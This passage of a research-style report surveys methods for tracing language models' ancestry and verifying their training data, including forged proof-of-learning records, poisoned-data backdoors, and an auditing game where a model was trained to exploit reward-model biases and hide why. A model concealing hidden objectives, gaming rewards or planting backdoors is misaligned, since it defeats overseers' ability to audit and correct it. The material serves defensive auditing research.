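The trace also remained detectable after long further training. A Pythia model still matched the order of the first 70,000 training steps after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. An OLMo model still matched its first pass through the data after training on a further 544 billion tokens, though the team needed 64 million tokens of text to show this.

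The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of Pythia-2.8B-deduped, which says that EleutherAI trained the model on the data without duplicates. The model showed no significant correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91), but it did with the order of the data that still contained duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so some of them may have drawn conclusions about a dataset it wasn't trained on.

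### What the test requires

The examiner needs the probabilities that the suspect model gives to particular texts. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities. For a model with about 7 billion weights, a million short passages take roughly 75 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. Some hosted models also report probabilities. If a service returns only text, the examiner can give it the beginning of each passage and check whether the next token it produces matches the passage. This method is much cruder, but with three million passages from OLMo's training data and one attempt at each, the p-value was still 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

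The harder requirement to meet is knowing the order in which the original model saw its training data, which few developers publish. Outsiders can test whether a model was made from Pythia or OLMo, but they can't do this for most popular open-weight models. The developers of those models can run the test privately, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they could let others check the result by disclosing part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

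With a partial disclosure, a dishonest developer could wait for a rival to release its model, calculate which passages are most probable under that model, arrange them accordingly and present the result as its own training order. The test would then give a very low p-value even if the rival's model had been made independently. To rule this out, a developer could publish a hash of its training order before the rival releases its model.

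A low p-value also shows only that the suspect model is not independent of the training run. The most natural explanation is that it inherited the weights. But text written by the original model contains faint traces of the training order, so in principle a model trained on enough of that text could produce a low p-value too. The experiments covered fine-tuned and averaged models, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

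### Tests that don't need the training order

Other tests work without the training order, but they lack the guarantee that the random shuffle provides. *Stemma* compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to work out which of two related models came first. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searches a list of candidates for all of a model's ancestors.

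| Test | What the examiner needs | Correct results | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement, as run by Li and colleagues | Text from both models and from some unrelated ones | Detected 146 of 160 related pairs | Linked 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs |
| *Stemma*, by Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities from the original, text from the suspect | Detected 86 of 98 related pairs | Linked at most 6 of 672 unrelated pairs |
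| *Witness Overlap*, by Li and colleagues | The weights of both models and of a third from the same family | Identified the parent in 95.3 percent of decisions | Chose the wrong parent in 4.7 percent |
| Set of ancestors, by Qiu and colleagues | Outputs from the suspect and from every candidate | Found both true ancestors among 50 candidates in 96 percent of trials | Named 2.1 models on average, where 2 were correct |

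The figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different models and asked different questions. The next-token test looks excellent in the first row, but the same test wrongly linked the Pythia twins. Li and colleagues compared descendants of one original with the originals of other families, and models from different families are easier to tell apart than two models trained on the same text.

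Prompt format made an even bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the same next-token test distinguished related pairs of models from unrelated ones. Its AUROC was 98.8 percent when every model received plain text, but only 55.6 percent, little better than guessing, when chat models received their usual chat formatting and base models did not. The weights were the same in both cases. A company that offers a copied model through a chat service would create this difference without trying to hide anything.

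### Shared mistakes in generated text

*Stemma* treats unusual mistakes shared by two models as evidence that one was made from the other. Shared correct answers are weak evidence, since any capable model should give them.

The examiner gives the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, showing the options of each question in several orders. The examiner keeps the questions where the original picks the same wrong option in most orders and clearly prefers it on average, then drops those where an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. The 40 best questions form the model's fingerprint. The examiner then gives the suspect model each of these questions with the options in four different orders and counts how many of the 160 answers match the original's choice.

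This selection greatly improves the test. The AUROC was 96.7 percent with the selected questions, compared with 75.1 percent with 40 random ones. Because the suspect model only has to choose an option, changes of wording or tone don't affect the result much. In a separate trial, the researchers added system prompts, role-play instructions and retrieved documents, and the AUROC rose to 99.5 percent.

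The 1 percent false-positive rate was measured on one collection of models and may not hold for others. It also applies to each comparison separately. If an examiner compared a suspect model with 100 unrelated models, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should rely on the score alone.

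The researchers also assume that the suspect's provider isn't trying to evade the test. The questions come from MMLU, a public exam for language models, so a provider could change how its model answers questions of that type. An examiner could use private questions instead, but the researchers haven't tested the method against a provider determined to evade it.

### Comparing weights, and telling parent from child

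Anyone who has the weights of two models can often tell that they are related by comparing the weights directly. Separate training runs start from different random numbers, so their weights in corresponding positions have little in common. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model stays far closer to its parent than any independent model would be.

A simple comparison of two models' weights is easy to defeat. Someone can reorder the units inside a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, which changes where the weights are without changing the model's answers. Some tests therefore compare activations, the internal values a model produces as it processes a prompt. One of them, REEF, measures which prompts produce similar activations within each model, and reordering the units doesn't affect that.

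These comparisons are symmetric. If model A is close to model B, then B is equally close to A, which doesn't help when each publisher accuses the other of copying. Li and colleagues resolve this with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. For a model A, they calculate the change in weights that leads from A to B and the change that leads from A to the witness W. They then measure how far the two changes point in the same direction:

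overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A)·(W − A) / (‖B − A‖ ‖W − A‖).

They repeat this starting from B, and the model with the lower overlap is more likely to be the parent. To see why, suppose each model has only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). From the parent, the changes that lead to the children are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the first child, the changes that lead to the parent and the other child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Both undo the first child's training, so they partly agree, and the overlap is about 0.71.

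Real models follow this pattern closely. Across 176 language models from 16 families, the average overlap was 0.02 when the calculation started from a parent and 0.55 when it started from a child. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the share of correct decisions from about 95 percent to 99.4 percent.

The method fails when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when both received similar training. If ρ is the overlap between the child's changes and the witness's, the parent has the lower overlap only when ρ is less than half the ratio of the child's change to the witness's. If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, the method gives a correct answer only when ρ is below 0.05.

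The test also assumes the examiner already knows which models belong to the family. Li and colleagues took the family trees from the models' pages on Hugging Face, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with what publishers declared. They added random noise to the weights and deleted some of them, and the method still worked well unless the deletions were severe and affected every descendant. They didn't test deliberate tampering. For a merged model, the method can usually show that it came after the family's original model, but can't show which models were merged.

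### A list of possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, because people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. Qiu and colleagues' test therefore returns a set of likely ancestors. They measure how much the suspect model's output differs from each candidate's over up to 100,000 short prompts. They then repeatedly shuffle these differences among the candidates to check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they add it to the set and repeat the check on the remaining candidates, stopping when no candidate passes.

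If the user chooses an error rate of, say, 5 percent, the set should contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95 percent of the time, given enough prompts. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of including models that aren't ancestors, so a set containing every candidate would satisfy it, although in practice the sets were small.

The statistical check tests whether all the remaining candidates are equally distant from the suspect. Unrelated models often differ in their distance from it because some were trained on similar text. A candidate can therefore stand out without being an ancestor, as Pythia's twin did in the test by Nikolic and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that models from the same family become more of a problem as the list of candidates grows. They tested models with up to 3 billion weights and present the method as a screening step before closer examination.

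They also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a developer has not copied anything. In their tests, the average p-value was above 0.85 when the list contained no ancestor and close to zero when it did. But the test covers only the models on the list, so a developer who copied a model could still get a high p-value if the list left that model out.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, there was a public dispute over whether similarity between two models showed that one was made from the other. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made Pangu Pro, which it presented as its own work, by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As evidence, the group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, which gives one number per layer for each type of attention weight. The resulting profiles of the two models were strikingly similar.

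Huawei's AI laboratory denied building Pangu Pro by further training another company's model. It said it had developed the model on its own Ascend chips and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Huawei's defenders objected that the same comparison finds high similarity between models that nobody believes are related.

Qiu and colleagues cite the paper behind the accusation as one of several reports that raise questions about supposedly independent models, which fairly describes the strength of its evidence. A profile of a few dozen numbers leaves out nearly all the information in billions of weights, and similar training methods could plausibly produce similar profiles. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can turn a high correlation into a probability of copying. These limits don't clear Huawei, because the test could be weak and its result still correct.

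The palimpsestic test would give much better evidence. Huawei published Pangu Pro's weights, and Alibaba presumably has a record of its own training order, so Alibaba could run the test. The test needs only the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text, so a change of architecture wouldn't prevent it, although the published experiments did not include upcycled models. To convince outsiders, Alibaba would also have to show that it had fixed the order before Pangu Pro appeared.

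### What lineage tests leave open

Each of these tests compares a suspect model with a possible ancestor that the examiner has already chosen, so none can trace an unfamiliar model on its own. If the true ancestor was never released, outsiders can't run the comparison, and the suspect may look as if its publisher trained it from scratch.

Copied outputs are also harder to trace than copied weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to recognise a model from its text alone by checking whether the text matched phrases from later training data more often than phrases from earlier data. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, and it took 19.2 million tokens to reach 0.0003.

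A second method needed far less text. The researchers repeated the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, though results varied widely. In tests on very small models, fine-tuning the original on about 1 percent as many documents as were used in its initial training made the method fail. A student model trained on a teacher model's text inherits at most these faint traces, so a developer who suspects imitation will probably need other evidence, such as records of who bought the outputs.

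A lineage test can correctly identify a model's ancestor without showing what was changed afterwards. Two backdoored models, BadSeek and one built by ProjectDiscovery, were made from Alibaba's Qwen models, and a working lineage test would confirm that. To find out what someone added, an examiner has to compare the suspect model with its ancestor, as Sun and colleagues did, and even that can miss a backdoor.

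## Proving which data produced a set of weights

A lineage test can show that one model's weights began as another's, but it reveals little about the training data. To verify the data, a user would need evidence that a stated dataset and procedure produced exactly these weights. Developers can supply such evidence, but usually only if they prepare before training begins.

### What outsiders can work out alone

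Membership inference means using a finished model to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a low loss on a sequence as the usual sign of memorisation.

Deciding what counts as a low loss is difficult. Suppose a model's loss is 2.1 on one news article and 2.9 on news articles in general. The model may have been trained on the article, or the article may consist of stock phrases that any model would predict. An examiner can check this with a second model that wasn't trained on the article. If the second model's loss is 2.2, the article is easy to predict. A single text can also have very little effect on a model, which is why the palimpsestic lineage test may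 need a million passages. And a low loss doesn't identify the source, because the model may have been trained on a copy or close paraphrase from another page.

Better tests could reduce these errors, but they would still cover only the texts the examiner thought to try. To show that a developer used one dataset and nothing else, an examiner would have to test every text outside it. Someone who planted poisoned documents won't reveal what they contain. Membership inference is therefore more useful for catching a false denial, for example when a model recites chapters of a book that its developer claims to have excluded.

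### Recording a training run, and forging the record

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps a record of training that an auditor can partly repeat. They meant it for disputes over who owns a model. A thief who steals the final weights doesn't have the record, and forging a convincing one was supposed to take at least as much work as training the model.

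1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which examples the model was trained on between checkpoints.
2. The auditor uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights look like fresh random numbers.
3. The auditor finds the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training that supposedly caused them.
4. The auditor accepts the record if each repeat ends within a distance δ of the recorded checkpoint.

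The tolerance δ is necessary because repeating the training on real hardware rarely gives exactly the same weights. It has to be larger than this variation but smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data.

Nobody had proved that forgery required much computation, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) soon produced forgeries that required little. The forger has the final weights and the dataset, and begins by inventing a starting point. The forger draws one random number for each weight, then puts the largest number where the model has its largest weight, the next largest where it has its next largest, and so on. For a model with weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and random numbers (−1.0, 0.2, 0.7), the invented starting point is (0.7, −1.0, 0.2). This starting point already resembles the finished model, but the statistical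 test accepts it because the test checks the numbers' distribution and not their arrangement.

The forger then invents checkpoints leading from this starting point to the final weights, each within δ of the one before. Finally, the forger makes small changes to the training examples until training on them hardly moves the weights. When the auditor repeats a segment, the weights stay close to the segment's first checkpoint, which is within δ of the next one. In most of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, forging a record took less computation than training honestly, and the forged records had smaller errors than the honest ones.

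### Proof-of-training-data

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, later proposed a way for government inspectors to use such records. Data-centre chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep a training transcript for each run, and inspectors would check that the transcript accounts for the snapshots. The proposal covers only large training runs, so it wouldn't catch someone who adds a backdoor to a finished model on a rented graphics processor.

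An inspector also needs a way to recognise a false transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define this problem as proof-of-training-data. With high probability, a valid protocol must lead the inspector to accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names a dataset other than the one that produced the weights. The protocol has to work against every cheater with a feasible amount of computing power, including one who uses more computation for the forgery than for the original training. Proof-of-learning considered only forgeries that take less computation than training. That makes sense for a thief who wants to avoid the expense of training, but a developer hiding a backdoor may be willing to spend more.

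Choi and colleagues offer a set of checks that catch the forgeries known at the time, but they don't claim to have a protocol that provably meets this definition.

One check takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and ∘ joins its results into one string. The developer may choose the number r, so it can train more than once on the same data. Public random number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the position of every example, so a forger can no longer adjust an example to produce a convenient update. Because r has only 32 bits, the developer has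 about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from, far too few to find starting weights close to a chosen target. This rule should also prevent the tampering with random numbers that some undetectable backdoors require.

This check doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the examples depend on what the model does during training, so nobody has them in advance. If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next learned to upload files in Alibaba's practice environments, as some of Cohere's critics suggested, the check would not have covered that part of its training.

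Segment replay remains the strongest check. The auditor starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and gets weights Ŵᵢ to compare with the recorded checkpoint Wᵢ. The error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by the average distance moved exposes the trick of using examples that hardly change the weights. If an honest segment moves the weights by 10 and the replay ends 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.01. If a forged segment claims a move of 10 but the replay stays where it began, the error is 10/5, or 2.

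### The memorisation test

Replaying a segment costs as much as training on it did. Choi and colleagues therefore also use a cheaper test, which, like the palimpsestic one, relies on models remembering recent examples best. For a text d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d.

If the average loss on texts kept out of training is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, memorisation is 0.15. On average, memorisation peaked at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained the text, and then faded. This happened in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. An invented checkpoint doesn't have this peak, because it wasn't trained on the data listed for it.

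The auditor can also use the test to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor measures how much memorisation of each text rises from one checkpoint to the next, and sets a threshold that 10 percent of the held-out texts fall below. Suppose only 1 percent of texts in an honest segment fall below it. If the developer skipped half of the segment, the skipped texts would behave like held-out ones, and about 5.5 percent of the segment would fall below the threshold. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives an upper estimate of 0.55 for the share skipped.

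| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump where the runs meet, and later checkpoints have no memory of the earlier data |
| Fills that gap with averages of the two models | The averaged checkpoints have not memorised their data |
| Trains on less data than declared | Too many texts show little rise in memorisation |
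| Adds undeclared data to a segment | The weights change more than in other segments, and a replay gives a different result |

The memorisation test did not detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Membership inference has the same limitation. Replay did detect undeclared data in both cases the researchers tried, when they added 50 percent more text of the same kind and when they added 5 percent more as program code.

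The memorisation and ordering tests, run on 1 percent of the data in each segment, use 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. Replay takes additional computing, and the auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues concede that any check using so little computing is almost certain to miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few examples, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also misses small direct edits to the weights. Memorisation also seemed to weaken near the end of training, when an attacker has most reason to add poisoned data.

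### How many segments an auditor would have to replay

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor replays s segments at random, the chance of replaying at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)^s. When 1 percent are false, 300 replays give a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. When one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is about 3 percent for 300 replays.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use an exact formula for an auditor who never picks the same segment twice. With N segments, of which k are false, the chance is

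1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a training run with 10,000 segments, this gives the following results.

| False segments | Chance that 300 replays include one | Replays needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 percent | about 300 |
| 10 | 26 percent | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3 percent | 9,500 |

Replaying 300 of the 10,000 segments takes about 3 percent of the compute used in the original training. The auditor would have to repeat nearly the entire run to be 95 percent sure of finding a single false segment.

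An attacker could plant a backdoor by altering only one segment. The 250 poisoned documents that produced a crude backdoor in a 13-billion-weight model came to roughly 400,000 tokens, fewer than the 491,520 used in a single training step of the GPT-2 experiments by Choi and colleagues. If the attacker instead spread the documents over 250 segments, 300 random replays would almost certainly include at least one poisoned segment. But that segment would differ from the declared one by a single document, and a replay that tolerates small errors might not detect the difference.

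No amount of replaying exposes poison in the declared dataset, because the developer really did train on that data.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Auditors need a tolerance because the same recipe can give different weights on different hardware. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions matters. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers near it are 32 apart. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result is −65,503, which rounds back to −65,504, and the total is 0.

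A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so such differences can accumulate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating a model's pretraining from the same data, code and starting weights. After identical safety training, the new models complied with noticeably different harmful prompts.

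Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a calculation give exactly the same result each time it runs on the same machine. Results can still differ between different kinds of chip.

Badash and colleagues deal with this by imitating the original chip. They run carefully chosen multiplications to work out how it orders and rounds its sums, then reproduce its arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The reproduction was exact in every test, for three generations of Nvidia chips and several number formats. Developers can then train at full speed, and an auditor only has to know which chip they used. But the method covers only matrix multiplication, the largest part of the work. A full replay also has to reproduce the other operations and the way many chips combine their results.

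### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

A developer can also make every chip follow the same rules from the beginning. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn did this for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn's software adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds them the same way on every type of chip. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how the work is divided. The order of the training data also stays the same however many machines are used.

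Gensyn published the weights, the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on a CPU or an Nvidia or Apple GPU and compare hashes. The hashes won't match if even one bit differs, so the check has no tolerance for small differences that could mask the effect of a single undeclared document.

Nobody can replay the whole run on one machine in a reasonable time. Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens in roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each. Judging by the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one of the graphics processors used for training would take about 15 minutes to replay a step and more than two years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check individual steps. Someone would have to coordinate them, because if they chose steps at random, many would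 pick the same ones, and 85,000 replays would cover only about 63 percent of the run.

A user who relies on the volunteers has to trust their reports of matches more than their reports of mismatches. If one volunteer finds a step that doesn't match, anyone can repeat it and confirm the problem. A false report that a step matched goes undetected until an honest person checks the same step.

Exact reproducibility made training about five times slower. On six machines with eight graphics processors each, Gensyn's software processed about 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for PyTorch, the standard library. Calculating a hash at every step slowed Gensyn's software further, to 169,400 tokens per second. The run took 29.5 days.

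To save time, Gensyn used 8-bit integers for much of the calculation. The model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a version trained with ordinary 16-bit numbers, so it gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. The model also scores lower on standard tests than OLMo 2 1B, which Ai2 trained on about ten times as much text. Few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown on a training run that costs millions of dollars, though it is tolerable for a small demonstration.

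For pretraining, Open-1B meets the most demanding standard of known data, since outsiders can confirm that this data and nothing else produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that being able to verify the data doesn't remove biases from the model. An auditor still has to recognise harmful documents among 400 billion tokens, and the checks don't cover any later fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant.

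### Replaying a fine-tuning run

Replay is much more practical for fine-tuning because the training is short. Xia and colleagues consider a client who gives a dataset to an outside company and wants to know whether the company fine-tuned the model as agreed. At each step, the company records the loss, the size of the change to the weights and a hash of the complete training state, and it saves checkpoints at regular intervals. After training, the company seals the record with a commitment so that it can't alter anything unnoticed. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the record is sealed. For each one, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before that step, replays the training through it, and requires the result to match the record exactly.

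In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults. They misreported the loss at step 19, misreported the size of the change at step 35 and skipped the update at step 51. The ten steps randomly selected for checking included step 35, where the company had recorded a change of zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The auditor stopped at that mismatch, having replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, while the original training took 363 seconds. It had not reached the skipped update, the only planted fault that affected the weights, but a separate check of that step caught it.

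Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut the time needed to detect an altered learning rate by 49 or 67 percent, depending on how many steps were affected. Detecting skipped updates that didn't look unusual took 38 percent longer than with purely random checks. To work out how many checks each method needed, the researchers used the locations of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest company could also report unremarkable figures for the steps it wanted to hide.

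The method needs the same type of chip and the same software for training and replay. Deterministic calculation and record-keeping slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent. The method does not address poisoned examples in the client's own dataset.

The auditor could replay a short run in full. This could help with the altered copies that strangers upload, if the uploaders published their data, settings, seeds and hardware details. Repeating a run as small as ProjectDiscovery's should cost less than $50. A match would show that a few hundred published examples explain the entire difference from the original model. A person could read all of these examples, unlike those in a pretraining dataset, but examples written by another model could still pass on traits that no reader would notice.

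### Rebuilding with independent tools

Replay doesn't protect an auditor from malicious replay software. Checking Open-1B requires Gensyn's library for reproducible arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If that library secretly altered the weights under certain conditions, it would alter them the same way during the replay, and the hashes would still match.

Thompson's attack on the compiler raises the same problem, and David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation presented a solution called diverse double-compiling. Suppose someone distrusts compiler A but has its source code and an unrelated compiler, T. They use T to compile A's source, producing a new compiler, X. X's machine code differs from A's because T translates programs differently, but X should do the same job because it comes from the same source. They then use X to compile A's source again. The result should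 match A bit for bit if A was compiled faithfully from its own source. A hidden attack in A would cause a mismatch, unless T contains the same attack.

An equivalent check for a model would need a second training program, written independently to follow the same arithmetic rules. An auditor would run it on the same data and compare the weights. One rebuild would be enough, because a model is not normally used in its own training. But if an earlier model generated some of the training text, the auditor would have to rebuild that model too.

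Auditors can replay Open-1B's training steps on chips from different makers, so tampering in one maker's chip or driver would cause a mismatch. This comparison would miss tampering in the library that every replay uses. Replaying the steps with an independently written library would expose it, but its programmers would need a complete description of how Gensyn's software orders and rounds every calculation.

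Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that exact rebuilding should do for AI what access to source code does for free software. Nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, so in his view the only possible audit is to confirm that the declared inputs produce the published weights. He points out that this requires more than disclosure. A developer can release all 17 components listed in the Linux Foundation's framework for open models without enabling anyone to reproduce the same weights.

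### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay also requires access to the training data, which many developers refuse to give. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a dataset produced a model while keeping the dataset secret. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights. These must be binding, meaning the developer can't later claim that they stood for something else, and hiding, meaning outsiders can't learn the contents from them (Liao, Wang and colleagues, *zkLoRA*, 2025).

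The developer then proves that each step of the calculation was correct. Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two lists will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million. Proof systems use a more elaborate version of this idea that also keeps the tables secret.

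The proof is easy to check but takes the developer a lot of work to produce. The developer has to convert every number into a form that suits the proof, then prove the forward calculation, the gradients and the weight update at every step. According to Liang and colleagues, the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 85,000 steps would take about 2.4 years, and each step of a language model involves far more computation. They also report that proving a privacy-preserving form of training can take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures.

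Liao and colleagues prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which is a smaller task because most of the weights stay fixed. They applied their method to models with up to 13 billion weights. It can hide both the training data and the model, but it doesn't cover the pretraining that produced the original weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving the training steps by proving something else. Their protocol has four stages.

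1. The developer and auditor agree on the model's architecture and on what to measure, such as the loss on a text.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer can no longer adjust the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights give the reported score.

Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These figures come from timing the operations separately. The length of training doesn't affect them, because the proof doesn't cover training. A model trained on poisoned data could pass if it did well on the chosen texts, even though Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training. People who have downloaded the weights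 have little use for the system, since they can run the test themselves. It is more useful to customers of hosted models, who can't see the weights.

Even a fast proof of the whole training run would not tell users what the training data contained. It would show that some fixed dataset produced the weights, but that dataset could contain a backdoor that nobody outside the company could look for. The developer could prove additional facts, such as that the dataset excludes particular documents, but someone would first have to think of those documents. The developer's commitment to the dataset would become more valuable if a backdoor later came to light, because a court or regulator could demand the data and confirm that the developer hadn't replaced it. Hardware attestation could provide similar evidence with much less computation, but users would have to trust the chip maker.

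### When the developer made no commitments

A developer who publishes a hash of the training data after training proves only that the dataset existed when the hash was published, and could have removed any poisoned documents before hashing it. For models already released without commitments to their training data, outsiders therefore depend on whatever records the developer kept.

If the developer saved the checkpoints and the data order, an auditor can still replay segments of training and test memorisation. Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation test on Pythia because EleutherAI had published both. Such checks are good at exposing honest mistakes, and the palimpsestic test revealed that the documentation of one Pythia model named the wrong dataset. The checks are weaker against a dishonest developer, who never committed to the starting weights and data order in advance and can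 invent them to fit the finished model.

If the developer kept only the data and settings, someone could retrain the model, but the new weights would differ from the originals. Even if the two models behaved alike, that would be weak evidence that the original was trained on the same data.

Outsiders can still disprove some claims about training data. If a developer says a model learned only from text written before 2024, but the model recites a 2025 article word for word, the claim is false. No comparable test can confirm that the developer disclosed all the training data.

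The developer can start keeping better records at any time by committing to the current weights, publishing the data for every later round of fine-tuning, and making each round replayable. Users could then verify every change to the model from then on, but they would still have to trust the developer's account of the pretraining.

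## What else trust in a model can rest on

Hardly any developer has published enough for outsiders to verify a model's pretraining data. If the fifth premise is true, and only a trusted source and known training data can justify relying on a model, almost nobody has good grounds to rely on one, whether it runs locally or on a provider's servers. This surprising conclusion depends on how much the data helps someone who examines a model, and on whether users have other grounds for trust.

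### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a game that bears on how useful training data is. One group trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes that include chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training then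 taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, so noticing only that it added chocolate to recipes was not enough.

Marks and colleagues reported that three of the four teams won the game. The teams tested the model's behaviour, studied its activations and searched its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without data failed. But that team also had only black-box access, so the result doesn't show whether it failed because it lacked the data or because it lacked the weights. It may also have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

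The losing team might still have succeeded. Marks and colleagues later had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed something about reward models. But this method depends on the attacker not expecting it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more intensively to conceal its objective, after which the method almost never worked.

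### Repeating the game with AI examiners

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning.

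The interpretability tools also depended on the training data. The agents could win when they read activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

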